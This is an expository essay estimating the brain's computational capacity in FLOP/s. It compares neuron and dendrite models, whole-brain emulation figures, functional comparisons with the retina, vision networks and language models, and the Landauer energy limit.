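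The best way to judge a model of a neuron is to see whether it can do the neuron's job, which biologists know for a few small circuits. In crabs and their relatives, a circuit of about 30 neurons produces the rhythms that drive the stomach muscles, and models of the Hodgkin–Huxley type, without dendrites, reproduce these rhythms well. Simulations of more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit showed that very different synapse strengths and cell properties could produce nearly the same rhythm. This suggests a model needn't copy every biological detail. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that the real one also moves smoothly between different modes of operation, which most models can't do.

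Complicated biology can do simple arithmetic. For example, a neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions appears to use the electrical behavior of its dendrites and cell body to take logarithms, add and multiply. A program could do the same calculation directly.

### One neuron, seven layers

The strongest evidence for a much higher estimate comes from dendrites. Channels in their membranes can produce spikes separate from those the cell body sends down the axon. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites spiked five times as often as cell bodies during slow-wave sleep and ten times as often during exploration. Energy is scarce in the brain, so Carlsmith infers that these spikes are probably important for something. In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues reported spikes in the dendrites of human cortical neurons too.

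In a 2021 paper, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tried to measure how complicated all this makes a neuron. They took an existing detailed simulation of a large pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of the rat cortex and fed it random spikes through synapses all over its dendrites. Using more than 200 hours of simulated activity, they trained artificial networks to predict, from the incoming spikes alone, the neuron's voltage at each millisecond and whether it would spike. They used the size of the smallest network that succeeded as a measure of the neuron's complexity.

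The method was first tried on an integrate-and-fire neuron. A network with a single hidden unit (one unit between the inputs and the output) predicted the neuron's behavior almost perfectly, which showed that the method could find a simple network when one was enough.

The full neuron was much harder to imitate. The group tried many ordinary networks, both deep and wide, but none worked. The first network that worked was a temporal convolutional network, which applies the same filters at each moment to a sliding window of past input. It had seven layers of 128 channels each and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input. Given one millisecond in which the neuron spiked and another in which it didn't, the network ranked the first as the likelier spike 99.1 percent of the time. Its predictions also explained 94.6 percent of the variation in voltage. It kept working, without further training,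 when the researchers replaced the random input with spikes that were bunched together in time or confined to a few branches.

They then looked for the source of the difficulty. Excitatory synapses in the model had AMPA and NMDA receptors. The current through an NMDA receptor depends on the local voltage, so the effect of one synapse depends on what its neighbors are doing. The current also lasts for tens of milliseconds, so each input matters for longer. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors and raised the input rate to keep the neuron firing as often as before, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units and 43 milliseconds of input was enough.

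They trained 137 networks of different sizes to imitate the neuron with and without NMDA receptors. With the receptors, only networks with five to eight layers reached their standard of accuracy. The neuron also became easier to imitate when they put synapses on only part of its dendrites, and a network needed just four hidden units to imitate a single branch with nine synapses. The complexity therefore seems to come from NMDA receptors and the shape of the dendrites together.

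Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network, which has 1,278 inputs, performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions per millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Using one such network for each of 10^11 neurons would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, 200,000 times Kurzweil's estimate for a brain.

If the single-layer network has the same 1,278 inputs as the seven-layer network, it performs about 7 million multiplications per millisecond, not far below the seven-layer network's total. Nearly all of these are multiplications by zero, because few synapses receive a spike in any one millisecond. If the inputs average one spike per second, a program that skipped the zeros would do about a thousandth of the multiplications. Skipping zeros would reduce the work much less in the seven-layer network, because more than a third of its operations come after the first layer.

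### Smaller models of the same neuron

Beniaguev and his coauthors called their network an upper bound because they had tried only two kinds of architecture and thought others might be more compact. They still suspected that the bound was fairly tight, because their method had found such a small network for the integrate-and-fire neuron. They released their data so that other people could look for a smaller network.

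The bound wasn't tight. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) used the same data to train a model that works more like a neuron. The convolutional network has no memory, so it must process its whole window of past inputs at every step. The new model carries a small set of memory values from one step to the next, and each value fades at its own rate. At each step, a small neural network with one hidden layer combines the faded values with the new inputs to update the memory. The model then predicts the voltage and spikes from the updated values.

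The convolutional network needed about 10 million adjustable parameters. The new model reached the same standard of accuracy for spikes with 53,000, and predicted the voltage much better. A second version, which first adds up the inputs from neighboring synapses as a dendritic branch might, needed only 8,000.

At two operations per parameter per millisecond, 8,000 parameters require 1.6 × 10^7 FLOP/s, or about 10^18 for a whole brain. This rough estimate is less than a thousandth of the deep network's 10^21, so most of that earlier figure came from the kind of network used to imitate the neuron. The new figure lies between Kurzweil's 10^16 for a functional simulation and his 10^19 for a detailed one.

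The neuron still isn't simple. Accuracy fell considerably when the researchers removed the hidden layer, so the inputs interact in ways that addition can't reproduce. The model also needed between 10 and 20 memory values, far more than the one or two variables in most simple neuron models.

All of this work concerns one simulated rat neuron with random input. A real neuron may be more complicated than the simulation. Shaul Druckmann, one of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted, did not think it obvious that even detailed compartmental models capture what a neuron does. On the other hand, the brain may not depend on a neuron's exact response to every possible input, in which case a much cruder model would be enough.

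### How much can dendrites add?

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested why dendrites might add little to the computation required. In many models, a branch of a dendrite adds up its inputs and applies a nonlinear function, such as a threshold, to the total. Dendrites form a tree whose branches merge on the way to the cell body, and a tree can't have more merging points than inputs, so the number of inputs also limits the number of nonlinear steps.

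Carlsmith illustrates the argument with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, counting one operation for each addition and ten for each nonlinear step. Without dendrites, the neuron adds all its inputs and applies one nonlinear step:

1,000 + 10 = 1,010 operations

Now suppose it has ten branches with 100 inputs each. Each branch adds its inputs and applies a nonlinear step, and then the cell body adds the ten results and applies a final one:

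10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 operations

The second neuron can do more interesting things with only 11 percent more arithmetic. Even if it had as many branches as inputs, the arithmetic would increase by a factor of only about 11.

Several of Carlsmith's experts found this kind of argument convincing, though Druckmann did not. Spikes that travel back up the dendrites could also complicate it, because signals would then flow in both directions.

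Carlsmith himself points out a bigger problem with the example, which counts all 1,000 inputs at every time step. If each input receives one spike per second, only one spike arrives in an average millisecond, and the neuron without dendrites needs about 11 operations for one addition and one nonlinear step. With 100 branches, each updated every millisecond, it would need about 1,100. So the argument works well for simulations that process every input at every time step. But if a simulation processes only the inputs that receive spikes, dendrites could increase the number of operations a hundredfold, unless the program can also skip inactive branches.

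### Does the complexity do useful work?

Predicting a neuron's behavior could take a lot of computation even if nothing the neuron does requires that much. It may take a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but the hurricane can't do everything the supercomputer can. Similarly, a seven-layer network can imitate a neuron, but that doesn't mean the neuron can do whatever such a network can.

The 2021 paper proposed testing this by training the network that imitates the neuron to do something useful, such as recognizing handwritten digits, and then trying to transfer the solution to the detailed neuron model. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons can do work usually thought to require large networks. Christiano was very skeptical that a single cortical neuron could classify digits. Beniaguev's thesis describes a first attempt at a far easier task, making a neuron respond when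 exactly one of two inputs is active, and discusses the technical difficulties of the approach.

In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) connected many of the memory-based model neurons into networks. They tested whether a network with a fixed number of parameters does better with more neurons or with more complicated ones. The networks had two tasks: adding two spoken digits that arrived as spikes, and predicting the next character in text from Wikipedia.

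For a fixed number of parameters, networks did worst when their neurons were very simple or very few. In the text task, the best network at one parameter budget had 512 neurons with 15 memory values each. With four times the budget, the best had 1,024 neurons with 25 values each, so the best use of the extra parameters was to increase both the number of neurons and their complexity. The researchers also found that a balance between the two worked best when they limited operations or running time instead of parameters.

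Those 15 to 25 memory values are close to the 10 to 20 that the same kind of model needed to imitate the rat neuron. The match may be a coincidence, since these networks were tiny compared with a brain. Still, the result makes it harder to assume that the complexity of cortical neurons is useless. It does not support a figure as high as 10^21, because the networks worked best with only moderately complex units.

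### Learning and other kinds of signal

The estimate has to include learning, since brains learn and a model with fixed synapses can't. The simplest learning rules, called Hebbian, strengthen or weaken a synapse according to how active the neurons on both sides of it have been, and take perhaps 3 to 5 operations per update. Gradient descent, the standard method in machine learning, works out how to change each weight to reduce the network's errors. This requires a second pass through the network in the opposite direction, which roughly doubles the computation.

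More complicated rules for how synapses change require more computation. If synapses change too easily, new memories erase old ones, and if they are too stable, the network can't learn. A model that Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi published in 2016 addresses this by giving each synapse several variables that change at different speeds. Carlsmith guesses, with little confidence, that the model multiplies the amount of computation by between 2 and 30.

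Many other changes are too slow to add much. In adult mice, for example, only 3 to 5 percent of dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit, appear or disappear over two weeks. A computer could use a great many operations on each change and still hardly affect the total. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 operations per synaptic event for learning, which leaves his overall range at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He calls learning one of the largest uncertainties in this method, because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns.

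Konrad Kording, one of the neuroscientists he consulted, suggested that the brain may learn by adjusting individual ion channels as well as synapses. A neuron has far more channels than synapses, so a model that had to adjust each channel would need much more computation.

Many of the chemicals that spread beyond a single synapse are neuromodulators, which change how whole groups of cells respond. They matter to behavior, but most act slowly. A neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release one packet of a neuropeptide, a large signaling molecule. The signal also reaches many cells at once, so a model could use one calculation for the whole group.

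Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, may also process information. In zebrafish, glial cells called astrocytes seem to keep track of whether the animal's actions are failing and trigger a change in its behavior. There are about as many glia as neurons, so if modeling each one took as much computation, the estimate would only double. By one calculation, a non-neuronal cell uses about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron, which suggests that glia compute less than neurons. But one human astrocyte may influence about two million synapses, so counting cells could understate their role.

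The electrical junctions between some neurons are fast and thought to be much less common than chemical synapses. But a simulation might have to update them at every time step, rather than only when a spike arrives, as with a chemical synapse. With one-millisecond steps and an average of one spike per second, they would have to be about a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses to need less computation in total. The electric fields that neurons create around themselves are less likely to raise the estimate, because they shift a neighbor's voltage by less than half a millivolt, while a resting neuron needs a rise of about 15 millivolts to fire.

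Most of the experts who had a view thought that none of these signals would add much to the total. Anthony Zador believed that something like an integrate-and-fire model was enough to describe a neuron's part in processing information. Several others disagreed or thought it was too early to say. Eric Jonas said that dendrites could conceivably require between ten and 100,000 times as much computation as simple addition. Erik De Schutter argued that evolution works by adding complexity and that many common simplifications have no solid scientific basis. Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the roundworm *C. elegans*, thought that people should plan for the highest estimates until they know what a model can leave out.

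These opinions are weak evidence in either direction. Carlsmith did not try to find a representative group of experts, and he suspects that his selection favored lower estimates. Many told him that views on the subject can come from gut feeling, the tradition a scientist trained in, or the wish to see one's own research as important.

### Simulating everything

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the cost of whole brain emulation, which means copying the workings of a brain in software, at different levels of detail. Carlsmith gives several of their figures:

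| What the emulation reproduces | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual spiking neurons | 10^18 |
| The chemistry of metabolism | 10^25 |
| The states of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| The random behavior of single molecules | 10^43 |

These figures are rough, and Carlsmith notes that the one for spiking neurons doesn't fit the method used for the rest. Multiplying 10^15 synapses by 10 operations and 1,000 steps per second gives 10^19.

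In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, participants tended to think that emulation required a level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and metabolism, or 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas both attended, though their own published estimates for the brain were 10^16 and 10^12. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because a faithful copy of a brain may need details that a machine that only had to perform the same tasks could do without.

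People who build large simulations have given similarly varied figures. The IBM group estimated in 2009 that simulating a human brain in real time would take more than 10^18 FLOP/s. Izhikevich thought it would take about a million processors running at 384 gigahertz, or roughly 4 × 10^17 clock cycles per second. In 2012 Henry Markram, who led a project to simulate the brain in detail, gave 10^18 FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation. In 2018 he said that simulating the brain's molecules in real time would take 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s. Each figure is the computation needed to run a particular model. The higher ones come from including more detail, and nobody has shown that the extra detail would make the model better at anything a brain does.

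A few writers have argued that the brain computes with parts much smaller than synapses. In 2002 the philosopher Paul Thagard counted the brain's proteins, about 10^17, as processors and arrived at 10^21 calculations per second. Jack Tuszynski reached 10^21 FLOP/s in 2006 by counting the possible states of microtubules, the hollow protein tubes that form part of a cell's skeleton. Others have proposed that neurons use quantum effects.

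Proteins and microtubules change state extremely often, but by Carlsmith's rule these changes count as part of the brain's computation only if they alter the signals that neurons send in ways a simpler model couldn't reproduce. He left microtubules out of his estimate, partly for lack of time and partly because he had the impression that they were not prominent in the field. His estimate doesn't rule them out, but including them would require evidence that they affect signaling, not just a count of their states.

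### Lessons from computer chips

A computer chip shows how far wrong such counting can go. Suppose someone who knew nothing about chip design tried to estimate the capacity of a V100 graphics processor from its parts. It has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, and its clock ticks about 10^9 times per second. Allowing one operation per transistor per tick, Carlsmith gets:

2 × 10^10 × 10^9 = 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s

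The chip delivers about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. It counts each transistor switch as a separate operation, but one useful operation takes many transistors switching together.

The same thing happens when people simulate a chip transistor by transistor. One group did this for the MOS 6502, which originally ran at about a million cycles per second. Their simulation ran at about a thousand cycles per second on a computer that ran at around a billion, so the newer machine used about a million cycles to reproduce one cycle of the old one.

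The brain may have similar redundancy. Single neurons are unreliable, so the brain could use many of them to represent what a digital computer would store as one number. Researchers who record from local networks of thousands of neurons often find that about ten variables describe most of the activity. If a program could work with those variables directly, it might need far fewer operations than any estimate that counts operations for every neuron and synapse. Carlsmith put this possibility first on his list of things to investigate if he had more time.

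We can't infer from the chip how redundant the brain is, or even that counting synapses gives too high an estimate. A model that leaves out the wrong details might fail to do what a brain does at all.

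## Estimates from machines that do the work of part of the brain

If a machine already does the job of some part of the brain, nobody has to know which details of a neuron matter. It is enough to measure how much computation the machine uses, decide what share of the brain does the same job, and divide:

operations per second for the brain = operations per second for the machine ÷ share of the brain that does the job

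Carlsmith calls this the functional method. It requires judging whether the machine does the whole job, not just the easy part, and how much of the brain the job occupies. For a program that uses 10^10 FLOP/s, the estimate for the whole brain is 10^12 FLOP/s if the job occupies 1% of the brain and 10^14 FLOP/s if it occupies 0.01%.

### Moravec's retina

The best-known estimate of this kind starts from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, chose it because biologists understood it well and roboticists had written programs that do similar work. The human retina has about 100 million neurons. Light-sensitive cells pass signals through several kinds of intermediate cell to about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Moravec assumed that each ganglion cell signals either an edge (a difference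 in brightness between neighboring points) or motion (a change over time) in one patch of the image.

Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina seemed to process about ten images per second, which is roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate frames. Doing the retina's job would therefore take:

10^6 ganglion cells × 100 calculations × 10 times per second = 10^9 calculations per second

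Moravec reckoned that the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

10^9 × 10^5 = 10^14 calculations per second

This is a hundredth of Kurzweil's figure, and with ten billion brains it would give a human total of 10^24. It allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions per second, which is probably too few to simulate a real one, but Moravec assumed efficient programs that would imitate groups of about a thousand neurons.

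### From the retina to the whole brain

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that he originally scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10^13. Scaling by size instead raised his estimate for the brain tenfold, although his figure for the retina stayed the same.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg objected to scaling by volume because the retina has to be flat to do its job, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute much more in the same space. He compared numbers of neurons instead, which makes the brain 1,000 to 10,000 times the retina. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's estimate might be ten to a hundred times too small, but this seems to be a slip. Multiplying the retina's 10^9 by his ratio gives 10^12 to 10^13, so Moravec's 10^14 would be ten to a hundred times too large.

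Moravec replied that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one neuron twice the size, with the same energy and materials. He therefore expected evolution to maximize computation per unit of volume rather than per neuron. He agreed that the retina is atypical, but thought this could bias the estimate in either direction. Because vision is so important and the retina must be thin enough to be transparent, evolution may have packed an unusual amount of computation into it. But tissue that doesn't have to be transparent may have allowed better designs.

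Moravec had a good reason to distrust neuron counts, but the retina's weight is uncertain too. He gave it as 0.02 grams, while Rahul Sarpeshkar, multiplying the retina's area by its average thickness, got 0.4 grams, which makes the brain only about 4,000 times as heavy as the retina. That ratio is within Sandberg's range for neurons, so Moravec's scaling by weight and Sandberg's scaling by neurons may not disagree much. Scaling by synapses is the outlier, and it relies on a figure of a billion synapses in the retina that Carlsmith couldn't trace to its origin.

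| Basis for scaling | Brain compared with retina | From Moravec's 10^9 | From a retina at 10^13 | From a retina at 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3–10^4 | 10^12–10^13 | 10^16–10^17 | 10^17–10^18 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3–10^5 | 4 × 10^12–10^14 | 4 × 10^16–10^18 | 4 × 10^17–10^19 |
| Synapses | 10^5–10^6 | 10^14–10^15 | 10^18–10^19 | 10^19–10^20 |

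The last two columns, also from Carlsmith, start from neural-network models of the retina that use 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as Moravec estimated.

### Predicting what the retina sends

Moravec counted only the detection of edges and motion, but the retina does much more. *The Standard Model of the Retina* (Meister, 2025) lists about 40 types of ganglion cell, each with its own circuit. Some fire when an object moves against its background but stay silent when the whole scene shifts, as it does whenever the eyes move. Others respond more strongly to an approaching surface than to a receding one. Still others fire near the leading edge of a moving object, which makes up for the slowness of the light-sensitive cells.

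More functions may not require much more arithmetic. Meister argues that one simple model explains most of what the retina does. In it, each bipolar cell, which links light-sensitive cells to ganglion cells, takes a weighted sum of the light that recently fell nearby. It passes on the result only if it is positive or nearly positive. A ganglion cell then adds up the outputs of many bipolar cells, sometimes subtracting signals from inhibitory cells. With different weights, the same circuit detects texture, direction or approach. The model mostly treats neurons as points, even though some retinal cells compute different things in different branches of their dendrites.

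Predicting exactly how a cell will respond to natural scenes is harder. According to *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), two layers of processing may not be enough, and deep neural networks are now the most successful models. In *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes*, McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017) recorded salamander ganglion cells' responses to photographs that jittered to mimic eye movements, then trained convolutional networks to predict the cells' firing. Accuracy improved with added layers up to three, then leveled off nearly as high as the cells' own variability allowed. A model with a single filter and one nonlinear step failed on natural scenes.

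Carlsmith based his estimates on two other networks. Maheswaranathan and colleagues published a three-layer network in 2019, also for salamander cells. Its predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with the recorded responses, compared with 0.8 for the cells' own reliability. The network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP to predict one second of one cell's activity. Most of that computation is in the first layer, which other cells can share, so predicting 2,500 cells would take only slightly more, or about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. Multiplying by a million ganglion cells gives 10^13 FLOP/s for the retina. This estimate depends heavily on how many cells share the first layer. With the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment, the network would use about 200 times as much computation per cell.

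The other network, by Batty and colleagues (2017), carries information forward from one time step to the next. It captured around 80 percent of the explainable variation in the firing of primate retinal cells. It takes about 10^5 FLOP for each step of 0.83 milliseconds, or about 10^8 FLOP/s. Carlsmith didn't know how many cells could share one network, so he counted one network for each cell, which gives 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina.

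Moravec's programs only have to detect an edge for a robot, while both networks have to predict when a particular cell will fire in response to it. Moravec allowed 100 calculations per ganglion cell, ten times a second. The network of Batty and colleagues performs about a thousand times as many calculations per cell at each step and takes 120 times as many steps per second. Nobody has shown that the rest of the brain needs the retina's output in such detail.

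The networks also probably use more computation than necessary. Carlsmith points out that a program that names the object in a photograph takes an input about 60 times as large as the 2019 salamander network's but uses half as much computation, about 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images per second. The program detects edges along the way and does much that the retina doesn't. Stephen Baccus, who helped build the salamander network, thinks a functional model of the whole retina might need only about one simple unit per cell, consisting of a filter and a threshold. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus* (2020), he doesn't think such a model would have to include dendrites or ion channels.

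Sarpeshkar's estimate for the retina fits this view better. He assumed one multiplication per synapse, 12 times a second, which comes to at least 10^10 FLOP/s. Scaling that up by the same factors of 10^3 to 10^6 gives 10^13 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain. But he didn't measure a working machine, and no model that runs on little compute yet does everything the retina does. Even the models that use far more compute handle only small black-and-white images from a narrow range of scenes, and don't adapt to changes in lighting. Carlsmith treats these larger models as weak evidence that the brain's work requires more than 10^17 FLOP/s.

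### The visual cortex

Scaling up from the retina also assumes that the rest of the brain is like it, although the retina probably learns less and has fewer connections and less feedback than the cortex. Starting from the cortex would avoid this assumption, but what a piece of cortex does is much harder to identify. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019), Meister doubts that neuroscientists will manage to assign each region its own function, because the regions are so interconnected that a signal put into one turns up in many others. The retina's function is easier to identify because all visual input to the brain comes through it.

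Carlsmith nevertheless tried the method on the visual cortex, using networks that classify photographs. These networks seem to resemble it in some ways. Some of their units detect lines and curves, as neurons in the visual cortex do. A model based on one such network explained about half of the explainable variation in the spiking of neurons in monkeys' primary visual cortex (V1), which handles the early stages of vision.

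The network he chose, EfficientNet-B2, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The correct label is among its first five guesses 95 percent of the time, roughly the same as for a person. It needs 10^9 FLOP per photograph, and people can recognize about ten images per second, so matching their speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s.

Everything after that is guesswork. The visual cortex has perhaps 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons, and Carlsmith's middle case assumes that it devotes one percent of its capacity to this kind of classification. He also multiplies the network's cost by 100, because people are better at recognizing objects in unfamiliar settings. On one set of photographs designed to test this, the performance of ordinary networks fell by 40 to 45 percent. A network that coped better, though still imperfectly, needed about 100 times as much computation. The middle case is then:

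10^10 × 100 ÷ (0.01% to 0.1% of the brain) = 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s

If the visual cortex devotes ten percent of its capacity to the task and the network needs ten times as much computation, the result falls to between 10^13 and 10^14. If the task uses one percent of V1 and the network needs a thousand times as much, it rises to between 3 × 10^16 and 3 × 10^17. Carlsmith admits he more or less made up the factor of a thousand.

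The share of the cortex is a bigger problem, because the cortex may have no distinct part that does the machine's task. In recordings from 307 neurons in monkeys' V1, the image explained more than 15 percent of the variation in spiking in only about half of the neurons. In mice, the neurons that represent what the animal sees also represent how it is moving. Carlsmith compares the problem to working out how much of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces.

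The estimate also depends on the choice of task. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Kate Storrs* (2020) reports Storrs's view that training a network only to name objects won't give it the robust vision that brains have. A leading network of the time used 300 times as much computation to locate several objects in one image as EfficientNet-B2 needs to classify a single image. Using that network in the middle case would raise the estimate to between 3 × 10^17 and 3 × 10^18. Storrs was more hopeful about V1 alone, and thought it possible to estimate the computation needed for its essential functions to within a couple of orders of magnitude.

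Carlsmith takes the comparison between EfficientNet-B2 and V1 as weak evidence that his range of 10^13 to 10^17 isn't much too low. An estimate well above 10^17 would require EfficientNet-B2 to use only about a thousandth of the computation needed to do the work of one percent of V1.

### Hearing, the cerebellum and translation

Kurzweil's functional estimates are lower than the 10^16 calculations per second he is known for. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he used sound-locating software by Lloyd Watts, who modeled human hearing. The software needed 10^11 calculations per second. Kurzweil took the brain regions that do the same job to be 0.1 percent of the brain, which gives 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

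He also cited a simulation of part of the cerebellum that took 10^8 calculations per second for 10^4 neurons, or 10^4 per neuron. At that rate, a brain of 10^11 neurons would need 10^15 calculations per second. This is really an estimate from a neuron model, and that model needs about as much computation per neuron as Izhikevich's.

In 2012 Kurzweil proposed that the outer part of the cortex consists of about 300 million "pattern recognizers", each a small group of neurons that learns to detect one pattern. He allowed 3,000 calculations for each cycle of a recognizer and 100 cycles per second:

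3 × 10^8 recognizers × 3,000 calculations × 100 cycles per second ≈ 10^14 calculations per second

The agreement with his earlier figure adds little evidence, because the result depends on his theory of the cortex and on inputs he chose himself. Of the three estimates, only the one based on hearing compares a brain region with a machine doing a similar job.

Kurzweil got 10^14 to 10^15 this way, but in 2005 he adopted the higher figure of 10^16 to be conservative. A margin makes sense if the figure has to be enough for one brain. Without it, however, his total for ten billion people would have been 10^24 to 10^25 instead of 10^26.

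Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes on nanotechnology and AI, argued in 2019 that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain. He compared the share of such a machine's capacity that a task would use with the share of the brain's. Deep Speech 2, a program that transcribes speech about as accurately as people do, needs 10^9 FLOP/s, or a millionth of the machine's capacity, while Drexler estimated that people use more than 0.1 percent of the brain's capacity for the same task. Google's translation system needs 10^11 FLOP/s to translate one sentence per second, or a ten-thousandth of the machine's capacity, and he estimated that translation uses about one percent of the brain's.

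| Task | Operations per second | Assumed share of the brain | Implied for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech (Drexler) | 10^9 | more than 0.1% | less than 10^12 |
| Translating text (Drexler) | 10^11 | 1% | 10^13 |
| Locating sounds (Kurzweil) | 10^11 | 0.1% | 10^14 |
| Classifying images (Carlsmith's middle case) | 10^12 | 0.01–0.1% | 10^15–10^16 |

Drexler's argument leaves plenty of room for error. For the translation example to imply more than 10^15, translating would have to use less than 0.01 percent of the brain. A more serious objection is that the programs may not do everything the brain does in the same task. Deep Speech 2 only transcribes a sentence, while a person who listens to it also understands it, remembers it and decides what to say next.

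### Language models

Large language models, the networks behind current chatbots, are a better test because one model does many kinds of intellectual work. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many use only some of their parameters, the active ones, for each token. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, usually publish the total and active parameter counts. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from July 2025, has about a trillion, with 32 billion active. Newer models have overtaken both, and the companies with the strongest closed models generally keep the models' sizes secret.

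To allow for larger models, suppose that one has 100 billion active parameters. Each takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token:

10^11 active parameters × 2 = 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token

2 × 10^11 × 50 tokens per second = 10^13 FLOP/s

Fifty tokens per second is many times faster than people speak, though models often write long reasoning before they answer. The calculation leaves out the computation that relates each token to the earlier text, which grows as the text gets longer. Even with ten times as many active parameters, the model would need only 10^14 FLOP/s.

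An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, so the example needs about one percent of its arithmetic capacity. Memory speed is a tighter limit, because at one byte per parameter the computer has to read 100 gigabytes for every token. That is 5 terabytes per second, which is faster than a single H100 can read. Companies therefore spread a model over several chips and answer many users at once, so that each reading of the parameters serves all of them.

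Models of this size can do some things that few people can. A model for mathematics that DeepSeek released in November 2025, with the same basic design as DeepSeek-V3, reached the gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. It wrote and checked many candidate proofs for each problem, so it used more computation than producing one stream of text takes. Running a thousand streams of the example model at once would take 10^16 FLOP/s.

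So roughly 10^13 FLOP/s is enough to do many written tasks at an expert's level, though harder problems may take more streams or more time. This is direct evidence about the simplest meaning of "equivalent to the brain", the computation needed to do a task by any method. It also makes very high estimates harder to defend as requirements for these tasks, even if copying neurons would take that much computation.

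This comparison doesn't give a number for the whole brain, because no one knows what share of the brain an expert uses to prove a theorem or write a program. A share of ten percent would imply 10^14 FLOP/s, and a share of 0.1 percent would imply 10^16. I find the smaller share hard to believe, since such work draws on language, memory and planning together, but I can't rule it out from this comparison.

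Language models also don't move a body. The cerebellum is important for movement, and it has most of the brain's neurons but uses less than 10 percent of its energy. Leaving out movement could therefore omit a large or small share of the brain's work, depending on whether one measures that share by neurons or by energy. Some researchers have reported people born without a cerebellum whose intelligence was mildly affected at most, though others dispute these reports. Carlsmith still counts the whole brain, because some human tasks, such as neurosurgery, probably depend on the cerebellum.

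Brains also keep learning, while a language model's parameters normally stay fixed once people start using it. It can use what a person tells it during a conversation, but this doesn't change the parameters. Almost all of its learning happens beforehand, in training, which takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

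A machine running at 10^13 FLOP/s would need about 10,000 years to do this. A brain at Kurzweil's 10^16 operations per second would perform as many operations in a little over ten years, so the computation used in training is much closer to what a brain performs in childhood than to what a single answer takes. But each person has to learn separately, whereas a developer trains a model once and copies it. Moravec predicted in 1998 that robots would work this way, with large computers at the factory doing the learning and passing the results to much smaller processors in the robots.

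## Limits set by the brain's energy use and communication

The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses 20 percent of its energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think* (2025). This is about 20 watts. Physics limits how much information any system can discard with that much power, so the brain's energy use gives a way to estimate an upper limit on its computation without assuming how neurons work.

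### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy it takes to erase a bit. Erasing means putting a memory cell that could hold 0 or 1 into one fixed state, so that no one can tell afterwards which it held. This halves the number of states the cell might be in and lowers its entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and at an absolute temperature T this takes kT ln 2 of heat. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the limit is:

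1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit

20 watts ÷ (3 × 10^-21 joules) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

The relevant temperature is that of the blood and skull, because the brain sheds its heat through them, as the physicist Jess Riedel explains in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020). Cold air around the head therefore makes no difference. The 20-watt figure is generous, since most estimates that Carlsmith found lie between 10 and 20 watts, and perhaps 40 percent of the brain's energy goes to tasks other than signaling, such as making proteins.

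Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, divided the same 20 watts by 1.3 × 10^-21 joules and got a higher limit, 1.6 × 10^22 operations per second. He probably used a base-10 logarithm by mistake. The formula needs the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693), but the base-10 logarithm (0.301) gives 1.29 × 10^-21 joules. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) also gives 2.97 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature, so the correct limit is 7 × 10^21 operations per second.

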